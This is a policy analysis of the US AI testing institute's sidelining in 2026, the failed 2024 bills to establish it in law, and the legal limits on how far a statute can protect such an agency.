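Both models are Chinese, and their developers had either released the weights or were about to. The instruction may therefore have applied mainly to American models that CAISI tested before release, since both the companies and the security agencies had reasons to keep that testing private. Officials may also have been happy to publish findings that embarrassed a rival. A further consideration with Kimi K3 was that Cairncross could not stop the British institute from publishing its own results.

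Even on Chinese models, the institute seems to have published less than before. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from November 2025, tested an earlier Moonshot model on software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics as well as cyber skills. The Kimi K3 assessment was preliminary and concentrated on cyber skills. Khanna complained that CAISI had also stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship, although under the AI Action Plan it was supposed to study both in Chinese models. The plan called for publication only "as appropriate", so officials could withhold the findings without contradicting it.

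On 8 November the Associated Press still described publication as stopped, but the institute's name appeared on other kinds of work that autumn. In October Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, released DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. It was the company's first benchmark from a partnership with the institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In late November NIST issued its draft guidance on measuring uplift. The guidance is about how to run a test, and Scale itself published the benchmark, so neither replaces the government's own findings about particular models. A company choosing a product, or a legislator deciding whether to regulate one, would most want to see those findings.

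### The decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In the month CAISI stopped publishing, the government made its most forceful interventions so far in the release of American models. The institute's tests could have informed such decisions.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, and in practice it took both models off the market. The legal basis was unclear, so six days later members of the House wrote to Commerce asking it to confirm that it had issued an "is informed" notice, by which the department tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They also asked how the department evaluated models and what distinguished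 these from other advanced ones.

Commerce lifted the restriction at the end of June, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plan, according to the Chinese financial journalist 张 in *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

CAISI played only a peripheral part in this, according to Transformer. Its staff seem to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but neither appears to have affected the outcome much. Transformer attributes the decision to a contest among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick, whose department formally made the decision, seems to have had less influence.

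Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) gives a similar account. Wiles had not usually handled AI policy day to day, but she listened to Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial sector and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council continued the work of Sacks, who had left his White House post earlier in the year. Cairncross held his own technical meetings and clashed with Bessent.

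CAISI's absence from press accounts is weak evidence by itself, because an advisory body can be useful without making the decision, and much of its advice may never become public. The companies' own documents are stronger evidence. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. A year earlier, OpenAI had credited CAISI with finding two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI may have found vulnerabilities in 2026 that the companies or the government kept private, but outsiders had no way to tell.

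Other officials continued to take the lead over the summer. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a plan to coordinate information about software vulnerabilities. According to 张, the published list of participating agencies included Commerce and Homeland Security but did not name CAISI. On 3 August the White House said that it had finished the voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start. Transformer had reported that CAISI would play a "crucial" role in the framework. That may be true, but outsiders could not check it without the text.

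Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration that same day asking for its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). The letter, which the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published, went to three cabinet secretaries and three senior White House officials. The omission of CAISI means little, because Congress normally writes to the heads of departments. But the senators evidently wrote to all six officials because they could not tell which of them was in charge.

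### The line to the White House

Reuters reported on 12 October that officials from the institute were to move to the White House. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that officials at the institute, by then called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the story does not name. The AP's sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

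Critics of the arrangement worried that the White House could politicise judgments on matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, or soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the AP the hope was that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would carry out policy in the public's interest. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

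The events of June give some support to both. Officials around the president decided what happened to Mythos and Fable, and the institute, several levels down in the Commerce Department, had little say. Staff who talk to the White House regularly might at least have their results read before the next decision. But White House officials also stopped the institute's reports and, if the Post is right, removed its director. Closer contact could make it easier for those officials to influence findings before anyone outside knew what the tests had shown.

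The AP overstated CAISI's independence when it called it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. It had always been part of NIST, under the commerce secretary, whom the president appoints and can dismiss. Its independence rested on custom and NIST's reputation for neutral measurement. An informal reporting line can weaken that custom and leave little record, because it requires no order or reorganisation plan that Congress could ask to see.

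The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions and instead pointed to the Super Intelligence Force, a group Trump had formally established to lead on AI. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, noted that the force had no statutory authority. Trump did not include Raman, the institute's acting head, among its four leaders.

### Money and staff

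Congress first gave the institute up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024. For 2025 it passed no detailed new budget and kept most agencies at about their 2024 funding. For 2026 it again appropriated "up to $10 million", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Funding therefore stayed about the same under both presidents, while Lutnick and the action plan added foreign models, international standards and federal procurement to the institute's work. This left less money for each task, even before accounting for inflation.

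Transformer puts the institute's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, and the AP puts it at $10 million a year. Both can be right, because the AP's figure is the appropriation alone, while Transformer's adds half of a $10 million loan that the institute receives over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money to update their technology. It raises what the institute can spend for now, but not the appropriation on which its longer-term budget depends.

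Congress limits the institute's appropriation to $10 million, but the executive branch has some control because NIST may spend less. The administration also controls the modernization fund and used it to give the institute more money, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was trying to deprive the institute of funds. Legislators of both parties have since looked for ways to raise the budget. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of a House bill to establish the institute in law, said even twice the current appropriation would be "insufficient" for its responsibilities.

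With several times as much money, Britain's institute has more than three times the staff of the American centre. Still, Transformer reports that many people consider the American technical staff among the best in Washington, and the centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. The AP mentions departures from the centre without giving a number. In a team that size, losing a few specialists could end a whole line of testing, even if the written mission stayed the same.

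### Abolished or sidelined

A government can abolish an institute by closing it, ending its budget and dismissing or reassigning its staff. It can also sideline the institute by leaving it in place but removing the things that give its work influence, such as a permanent leader, the freedom to publish and a role in decisions. Sidelining can be done with a few phone calls, while abolition is public and hard to undo because the specialists leave and the agreements with companies lapse.

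The Trump administration sidelined the institute but never closed it, although no statute prevented it from doing so. CAISI kept its appropriation, received a loan and signed agreements with three more leading developers, and its staff kept testing models throughout the summer of 2026. But it lost two directors in three months, stopped publishing most of its assessments and had little influence over the year's most important decisions about frontier models. Transformer reached the same judgment in July, writing that CAISI was not under threat but "has been sidelined".

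For much of 2026, the administration seems to have thought the work important. Once models like Mythos appeared able to threaten banks and infrastructure, the Treasury, the NSA and the White House all wanted control over testing, and a small team in a standards agency could not compete with them. That would explain why the government did more about frontier models in 2026 while its specialist testing body had less influence. It explains Burns's removal less well, since the reported objection was to his former employer.

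Sidelining an institute is also easier to reverse than abolishing it. This president or a later one could appoint a director and lift the restriction on publishing within days, if the people who know how to run the tests are still there.

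## The US authorization bills of 2024 and why they failed

In 2024, before either institute changed its name, members of Congress from both parties introduced two bills to establish the American institute in law, since it existed by executive decision. One committee in each chamber approved its bill, and OpenAI and other large AI companies endorsed the effort, but neither the full Senate nor the full House ever voted on its bill.

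### What the two bills would have created

Senators Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced S. 4178 in April. The version the committee sent to the full Senate, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), would have added an Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute to the NIST Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9497 in September. Their *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) would have amended the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 to create a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, also under the head of NIST.

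| Provision | S. 4178, as reported to the Senate | H.R. 9497, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Mission | Help companies and agencies to develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems | Advance the measurement of AI reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety; support NIST's laboratories and voluntary standards; inform governments, companies and the public |
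| Deadline for setting it up | 90 days after enactment | None, and only if Congress provides money |
| Leadership | No post of director | The head of NIST or a designee |
| Staff | No limit on ordinary staff; up to 30 specially hired experts across NIST until the end of 2035 | No limit on ordinary staff; two more years of NIST's existing power to hire 15 such experts |
| Money | No sum for the institute | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 |
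| Sunset clause | None for the institute; seven years for the testbeds | Six years for the whole centre |
| Reports to Congress | Yearly on an outside consortium; two on the testbeds | Yearly on budget, goals and priorities; one on the consortium |
| Enforcement powers | None added | None added |

The figures of 15 and 30 limit how many technical experts NIST may appoint outside the normal federal hiring process. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), an advocacy group's clause-by-clause analysis, wrongly treats them as caps on each body's staff. Either body could have hired other people through ordinary channels, as far as its budget allowed.

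Under the Senate bill, the institute "shall" carry out seven functions. It was to assess AI systems using public information or information that companies volunteered, support red-teaming, publish tools against attacks such as data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), and help companies find and fix weaknesses. The other functions were detecting and labelling synthetic content, testing existing metrics, and coordinating with similar institutes abroad.

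Obernolte and Lieu's bill gave the centre a broader purpose but looser duties. Under the bill, the centre's work "may include" evaluating what AI systems can do. The centre had to assess how people could use AI systems to create risks for economic or national security, and to support research on risks "across several timescales". That phrase left room for research on loss of control, although the bill's only example was "demonstrable safety risks". Lutnick also used the word "demonstrable" in 2025 when he told CAISI what to focus on.

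Unlike the Senate bill, the House bill would also have required the head of NIST to hold the centre to existing policies on scientific integrity. The head would have had to give staff, outside researchers and members of the public confidential, anonymous ways to report violations.

Both bills would have protected companies that cooperated. H.R. 9497 barred federal, state, local and tribal agencies from using information that a company gave NIST for this work to regulate that company. The Future of Life Institute called this "highly risky" because it would apply even if the information revealed an urgent danger. S. 4178 exempted material that a company deemed confidential from freedom-of-information requests, and allowed only the company and the AI safety institute to see it. Read literally, this would have stopped the AI safety institute from sharing such material with the defence or homeland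 security departments, and the Future of Life Institute wanted an exception for those departments.

### Where the weapons threats appear

The mission and functions of the Senate's institute do not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Nor do they mention loss of control. The weapons threats appear in section 102, which told NIST and the Department of Energy to set up a joint testbed programme within a year. The programme had to give priority to finding security vulnerabilities in AI systems, including with respect to:

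- autonomous offensive cyber capabilities;
- cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI software and beyond;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and threats to critical infrastructure and energy security;
- any other capabilities that the two agencies thought necessary.

NIST and the Department of Energy could use classified testbeds at the national laboratories for this. They also had to consider how their tests applied to models that were trained mainly on biological sequence data and could help someone create a pandemic or a biological weapon. Developers could volunteer their foundation models for testing under the same programme.

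In the April version of the bill, the institute's director would have run the voluntary tests of foundation models, and the agencies could have published reports on the findings for a general audience. The later version assigned the tests jointly to the head of NIST and the energy secretary, and dropped the provision on public reports. It also redefined "Institute" in section 102 to mean NIST as a whole. NIST and the Department of Energy could therefore have carried out every duty in that section without giving the safety institute any of the work.

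Other provisions also became weaker. In April, Cantwell and Young proposed a director who would report directly to the head of NIST, and listed regular capability evaluations among the institute's functions. The reported text omits the post and replaces the regular evaluations with "supporting" red-teaming. A clause about the Energy Department's money still refers to "the Director of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute", presumably a leftover.

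Cantwell and Young had made these cuts before the committee voted. Their substitute amendment, which replaced the bill's entire text, is the Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). It has the same mission, functions and list of threats as the reported bill. The committee added provisions that would bar organisations under the control of China and certain other governments from using the institute's resources, create a nonprofit foundation to support NIST, and require audits of temporary fellows and contractors working for agencies under the act.

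It also added section 304, which came from Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican. The section would have required the president, within a week of enactment, to forbid agencies from promoting a list of ideas about race and sex. One was that designers should make AI systems equitable and prevent disparate impacts on protected groups. Agencies also could not have encouraged developers to carry out equity assessments. The bill would have written the institute into law while restricting federal work on bias, almost a year before Lutnick left bias out of CAISI's mission.

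Other bills that year addressed some of the same issues. The TEST AI Act dealt with testbeds run by NIST and the Department of Energy, and the VET AI Act would have required NIST to write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators of AI systems. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues went further in December, when they introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created a separate office in the Commerce Department to guard against catastrophic biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks from the most advanced models. With only weeks left in the session, the bill had no realistic chance of passing.

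### The committee votes

The Senate committee planned to consider S. 4178 in May but took it off the agenda, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). More delays followed. Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported that by late July, Cruz had filed dozens of amendments to the bills on the agenda. Two days before the committee met, more than 45 companies and organisations urged Congress to pass the bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. Cantwell said at the meeting that it was hard to get Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, and Palantir, a defence software company, to sign the same letter.

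On 31 July the committee approved S. 4178 by voice vote, in which members call out "aye" or "no" and the clerk does not record names. Forbes' recording of the session shows that Cruz first forced roll-call votes on three amendments, which would have barred environmental assessments of AI, rescinded Biden's executive order, and required Congress to approve agreements with foreign governments on regulating AI. The first two failed 14 to 12 and the third failed 15 to 11.

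Young evidently saw no contradiction in voting with Cruz to rescind Biden's order and then supporting his own bill to codify the institute. Cantwell pointed out during the debate that the order was not in any of the legislation before the committee except Cruz's amendment. Republicans could therefore reject Biden's policy and still want the institute. Every Republican who voted on rescinding the order supported Cruz, but nobody asked for a roll call on the bill itself, so the voice vote left no record of how many of them opposed it.

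The House moved faster. Obernolte and Lieu introduced H.R. 9497 on 9 September, and the science committee approved it two days later, also by voice vote, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chairman and a co-sponsor, said that the AI bills under consideration imposed no "regulations and burdensome requirements". The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Center for AI Policy among the bill's endorsers. AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* records no action on the bill after the committee vote.

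### Cruz's objection and Young's reply

In his opening statement of 31 July, published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* (Senate Commerce Committee), Cruz argued that private companies had built AI without the government's help, and that light regulation since the early internet had let the American economy pull far ahead of Europe's. He said some of these companies now described their own products as uniquely dangerous, although "these existential dangers are all theoretical". By his account, their former employees took government jobs and wrote the rules for "responsible" use, and the companies then applauded a new bureaucracy whose costs would fall hardest on smaller competitors. Cruz called this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to oversee it.

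Cruz also expected agencies to adopt NIST's voluntary guidance as the standard for regulating companies. NIST's latest guidance on generative AI listed misinformation, environmental impacts and historical bias among the technology's risks. He favoured narrow laws against specific harms, such as his Take It Down Act on sexual images published without consent.

The argument about voluntary standards is the hardest to answer. The bill gave NIST no new enforcement powers, but nothing in it prevented another agency from copying a NIST standard into a regulation or a government contract. A company could then face an obligation that Congress had never debated. A statute would also have kept a later president who disliked the institute's standards from getting rid of it just by withdrawing the policy that led to its creation. The bill's supporters wanted this permanence, and Cruz had good reason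 to resist it if he thought the institute's work would lead to regulation.

The charge of capture also had some basis. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had all endorsed the bill that week, according to Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances*. The bill also let companies decide which of their information to keep from the public. But Cruz exaggerated when he described the institute as "run by White House political officials and members of big tech". The bill placed it under the director of NIST, who had to consult a consortium that included universities and civil society as well as companies. Cruz also accepted that cybersecurity vulnerabilities were a risk Congress could guard against now, and section 102 of the bill made them a priority for testing.

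Cruz drafted an amendment to replace the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on the AI regulations in Biden's order, in the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, or in any similar document. It would also have required Congress to approve all major AI rules that the Commerce Department issued. No other senator co-sponsored the amendment. Axios later wrote that Cruz had raised it at the committee's meeting, but members did not vote on it when they considered S. 4178.

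The amendment concerned only federal rules. It was separate from the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which senators voted 99 to 1 to remove from a larger bill the following summer (EPIC, *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium*, 2025).

Young replied in December, when the bill was already failing. He told Axios that he would reintroduce it the next year and was "happy to call it something else and edit the legislation if necessary", adding that "there has never been a person that has offered a substantive objection". Offering to change the name was a real concession, since a new name would have done the institute little harm and might have made it easier for Republicans to accept, but it would not have answered Cruz's argument about voluntary standards. That argument was substantive even if Young thought it mistaken, so his claim that nobody had offered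 a substantive objection was unfair to Cruz.

### The autumn campaign and the defence bill

After the committee votes, supporters had until the session of Congress ended in early January 2025 to pass the bills, which would otherwise lapse. Lawyers following the bills had doubted from the start that they could pass on their own. In *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), the law firm Mintz pointed to the August recess and the coming election, and guessed that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, would try to attach AI provisions to legislation that Congress had to pass by the end of the year. The annual defence bill was the obvious candidate, since Congress had used it to enact the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which gave NIST its existing powers over AI.

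In October, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic and others wrote to Congress again. According to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, they argued that writing the work at NIST into law before the end of the year would help the United States keep its influence over technical AI standards. The Center for AI Policy appealed separately on 7 November, two days after Trump won the presidential election.

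The campaign was urgent because the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order. MeriTalk wrote in August that the institute's existence beyond 2024 was in some doubt unless Congress acted, and NOTUS wrote after the election that repeal could jeopardize its future. Both outlets wrongly assumed that the order had created the institute. The Center for AI Policy warned more accurately about action by the Commerce Department itself.

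In the weeks after the election, some supporters still expected to succeed. Obernolte told NOTUS he was "highly confident that at least part of it will be able to move", whether in the defence bill or by another route. Lieu thought there was a reasonable chance. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who had just added his name to the Senate bill, argued that agencies could not each afford to hire their own AI experts but could share those at NIST.

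Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House AI task force, was more pessimistic. He said Republicans would not support anything that might cost money or look like regulation, and he said of the bills, "If it doesn't come with more money, it's just noise." NOTUS reported that neither bill included dedicated funding. H.R. 9497 did authorize $10 million, but it appropriated nothing, and the sum only matched what the institute already received.

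### The collapse in December

By mid-December the effort had failed. Schumer said that he and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, had agreed to finish AI legislation before the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans had walked away after the election. He said he and Johnson were still discussing future opportunities. Axios reported that a few Republican senators, including Cruz, had blocked lawmakers from adding several AI measures to the must-pass bills. Cruz told colleagues he saw the measures as an extension of the Biden administration's regulatory approach. Congress passed the annual defence bill that month without codifying the institute.

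Cantwell reported S. 4178 to the Senate on 18 December, twenty weeks after her committee had approved it. The same day, the Congressional Budget Office completed its estimate for the House bill, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (Congressional Budget Office, 2024). The office found that the bill would not affect direct spending or impose mandates on companies or on state and local governments. The estimate came too late to make a difference, and both bills lapsed when the new Congress convened on 3 January 2025.

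### Why the bills failed

Cruz's opposition is the most direct explanation. The Senate passes most uncontroversial bills by unanimous consent, so a single senator can block one by giving notice of an objection, known as a hold. Overcoming a hold usually takes the majority leader several days of floor time and 60 votes. Attaching a bill to the defence act does not get around such opposition, because negotiators usually add outside provisions only if the senior members of both parties on the relevant committee agree. Cruz was the senior Republican on the relevant committee for S. 4178. He had said in the summer that he would oppose the AI bills unless the sponsors amended them before they reached the floor, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024).

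Cruz was less isolated than the moratorium's lack of co-sponsors suggests. Seven Republicans on the committee voted against the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers access to computing power and data, according to Hill Heat's *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee* (2024). That bill had nothing to do with safety testing, so some of its opponents may also have disliked S. 4178, though they could easily avoid saying so while Cruz was objecting.

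The House's inaction is harder to explain this way. Cruz had no vote there, Republicans held the majority, and Obernolte and the science committee's chairman both supported H.R. 9497, but the bill did not come to a vote. House leaders may have seen no point in passing a bill that the Senate would block, or may have been waiting for the agreement that Johnson and Schumer were discussing. In either case, the House would have failed to act because of the deadlock in the Senate, but the record does not show whether either explanation is correct.

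Schumer blamed the election. Republicans had won the presidency and the Senate, and Cruz was about to become chairman of the Commerce Committee. If they waited a few weeks, they could write any AI legislation themselves, with a president who had promised to discard Biden's policy. This explains why a deal that seemed possible in the autumn failed in December, but not why Cruz objected, since he had already made his full objection in July. Schumer also had an obvious interest in blaming the other party. Obernolte and Rounds, both Republicans, did not turn against the bill after the election.

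Cruz's objection was so effective because little time was left. With only days remaining, supporters needed either unanimous consent or a place in the defence bill, and Cruz could obstruct both. If Schumer had had weeks, he could have let the Senate debate the bill and outvoted Cruz. Democrats were partly responsible for the shortage of time. They controlled the Senate all year, but Cantwell's committee did not vote on the bill until the end of July. Schumer, a co-sponsor who decided what came to the floor, gave S. 4178 no floor time in September, when the election was still undecided and Republicans had more reason to compromise.

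## What a US statute can and cannot stop a later government from doing

A commerce secretary can close or redirect a body that a predecessor created by executive decision. If Congress created the body by statute, closing it normally means repealing or amending the act, which takes a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. According to Lewis (2004), *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, opponents who want to end a statutory agency must also persuade the committees that authorize and fund it, while those who want to end an agency that rests on executive action may need to persuade only the president.

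That strongly protects the agency from abolition, but it controls much less of what the agency does in the meantime, because officials still decide how to carry out the act, how to divide the money and whom to employ.

### Programmes that no statute requires

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) shows how little protection a programme has when no statute requires it. The Indian Health Service, which provides health care to American Indians and Alaska Natives, ran the Indian Children's Program for several years to help disabled children in the southwestern states. Congress gave the Service one lump sum a year for all its work and had never specifically authorized or required the programme (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *Lincoln v. Vigil*, 2013). In 1985 the Service ended the programme and moved its resources to a nationwide effort to help disabled children. Children who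 had been eligible for treatment sued.

The Supreme Court ruled for the Service. The Administrative Procedure Act allows people to challenge federal agencies' decisions in court, except those "committed to agency discretion by law". The justices held that ending the programme was such a decision. They also held that the Service did not have to publish a proposal and invite comments first, as agencies usually must when they make regulations. Under the ruling, Congress can still restrict how an agency uses a lump sum by writing the restriction into a statute, and courts can still hear claims that an agency violated the Constitution.

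The US institute's testing was in much the same legal position as the children's programme. No law required the tests, and the institute's appropriation set no minimum for spending on them. If a commerce secretary had dropped all testing for biological weapons risks and someone had sued, the government would probably have cited *Lincoln v. Vigil* and won.

### "Shall", "may" and the orders a court can give

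Congress can change that by writing "shall" instead of "may", which normally turns a permission into a duty. But a duty helps a plaintiff only if a judge can order officials to carry it out, and many duties are too general for that.

The main ruling on this point is the Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance*, from 2004. Congress had told the Bureau of Land Management to keep certain areas suitable for protection as wilderness. An environmental group argued that the Bureau was breaching this duty by letting people drive off-road vehicles there. Nobody disputed that the duty was mandatory, but the group lost because the justices held that a plaintiff can compel an agency to act only where it has failed to take a "discrete agency action that it is required to take".

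The wilderness duty failed that test because Congress had fixed the aim and left the Bureau to decide how to achieve it. If the complaint was only that the Bureau was generally falling short, a judge had no specific action to order. The Supreme Court wanted to keep judges from interfering in choices that the law leaves to agencies, and a judge who enforced a broad aim would soon be supervising the Bureau's daily work. Even when a statute sets a deadline, if it leaves the content of the decision open, a judge may order the agency to decide by that date but may not dictate what it decides.

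Three invented clauses show what this means for an AI testing body.

| Clause | What officials could still choose | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|
| The director may test AI models for their ability to help make biological weapons | Whether to test at all | Nothing |
| The director shall support research on the safety of AI models | Which risks to study, and how much to spend on each | Probably nothing, because the clause names no discrete action |
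| The director shall test two models a year for their ability to help make biological weapons, and publish a summary by 31 December | Which models to test, by what methods, and how much detail to publish | Two tests and a summary, but not a particular method or finding |

The second clause is the easiest to misjudge because it contains the word "shall" and supporters could fairly describe it as a mandate for safety research. A director could stop all work on loss of control and still comply by funding research on something else. The third clause would keep a specific test going but would not ensure that the test is good. A director who wanted to find nothing could choose two weak models.

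A clear duty to test models could also go unenforced in court because nobody is entitled to sue over it. Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff can show a concrete injury that a ruling would remedy. The children in *Lincoln v. Vigil* had lost medical care, but a citizen who fears that an untested model might one day help a terrorist would struggle to show a comparable injury. Courts rarely let individual members of Congress sue because an agency has ignored a statute.

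The word "shall" still has some effect. Most officials follow clear statutory duties without waiting for a lawsuit, partly because government lawyers tell them to and congressional committees ask about missed deadlines. A specific duty gives a committee something definite to ask about, but this pressure depends on whether the committee's majority wants to apply it.

### Withholding the money

Officials can also leave a duty in place but withhold the money for it. Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974, after President Richard Nixon refused to spend large sums it had appropriated. Under the Act, a president who wants to cancel an appropriation must ask Congress. He may withhold the money for 45 days of continuous session while Congress considers the request, and must release it if Congress does not agree. He may also delay spending for a few reasons, such as to provide for contingencies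 or achieve savings, but not because he disagrees with the policy. The Comptroller General, who runs Congress's audit office, can sue to have the money released, and did so once in the Act's first 50 years.

The Act covers money that Congress has appropriated, whether or not a separate statute authorizes the body that spends it, so a founding statute would have added little to this protection. The protection depends more on how precisely Congress describes the purpose of the money. If an appropriation requires an agency to spend $10 million on testing AI models, a president who blocks the spending is impounding funds. But if the agency receives a large sum for all its laboratories, officials can move money from AI testing to another laboratory without impounding any of it, because they still spend the full amount.

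In late August 2025 Trump tested the limits of the Impoundment Control Act by asking Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The fiscal year ended on 30 September, so the money would expire before the 45 days had passed. Aid groups sued, but on 26 September, in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition*, the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while the case continued. The majority thought the government had shown enough, at that early stage, to support its argument that the Act barred the groups from bringing this kind of suit. The order was not a final ruling, but if the courts adopt its reasoning, the intended recipients will often be unable to sue for the money under the Administrative Procedure Act, and enforcement will depend much more on the Comptroller General.

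### Removing the people in charge

For most of the past century, Congress protected some agencies by allowing the president to dismiss their leaders only for cause, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. Congress then gave many other commissions similar protection.

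In 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC. According to HR Dive, the only reason he gave was that her continued service did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices upheld his power to dismiss her in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 precedent. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so any officer who uses part of that power must answer to the president, who can dismiss them at will.

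The ruling covers only the FTC, but the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar commissions without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the justices made an exception for the Federal Reserve, upholding its governors' protection because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition".

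It is less clear whether Congress could still protect the director of an AI testing institute. Roberts did not fully define executive power, but he wrote that an agency exercises it when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. His examples were issuing binding regulations, deciding cases and suing in the government's name. An institute that tests models with the developers' consent and publishes voluntary guidance does none of these things, so the ruling arguably does not apply to its director.

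I would not expect Congress to rely on that argument, and there are signs in the opinion that it would be risky.

Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Roberts accepted that some offices may have no executive power, but his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, not ordinary agencies. He also wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions" but may not "foist" them on the president. A body that worked for Congress might qualify as assisting it, but that would be harder to argue for a body inside the Commerce Department.

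The commerce secretary appoints the institute's director, who would therefore be at most an "inferior officer", one who works under a more senior official. The Supreme Court had twice allowed Congress to restrict the removal of certain inferior officers, but the Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* may have called those decisions into question, along with the job protections of ordinary civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the opinion was exceptionally broad, and the publication reported that it could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees.

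Congress can still require the Senate to confirm an inferior officer, or prevent a commission from acting without a minimum number of members. It can also take powers away from an agency or move them elsewhere, although Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that a president would probably veto a bill that reduced his control. None of these measures stops a president from dismissing a director. The Senate can refuse to approve the replacement, but an empty post may suit a president who wants the agency to do less.

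### Dismissing the staff

An agency can lose its staff even if it keeps its statute, budget and director. In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to prepare for large-scale layoffs. A federal judge in California blocked the order, but on 8 July, in *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees*, the Supreme Court lifted the block because it thought the order was probably lawful. The Court expressed no view on whether any individual agency's layoff plan was lawful.

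Six days later, in *McMahon v. New York*, the Supreme Court let the Department of Education dismiss nearly 1,400 employees while a lawsuit continued. Congress had created that department by statute and given it many duties. The majority did not explain its decision. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that only Congress can abolish the department and that the president may not achieve the same result by removing the staff it needs.

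Both orders were temporary, and neither settled whether officials may cut an agency's staff so deeply that it cannot perform its statutory duties. Sotomayor's argument remains open. But a final ruling can take years, and specialists who have found other jobs by then may not come back, so a late win could do little to restore a small testing team.

### How long agencies last with and without a statute

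The rulings define what a government may do to a statutory agency. Political scientists have studied what governments did, mostly by measuring how long agencies survived. *Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002) covers 425 agencies created between 1946 and 1995 and listed in the *United States Government Manual*, the government's official directory.

| How the agency was created | Number of agencies | Average life, in years | Share with its own budget line | Share with leaders on fixed terms |
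|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 180 | 17.6 | 71% | 31% |
| Executive order | 43 | 8.8 | 42% | 0% |
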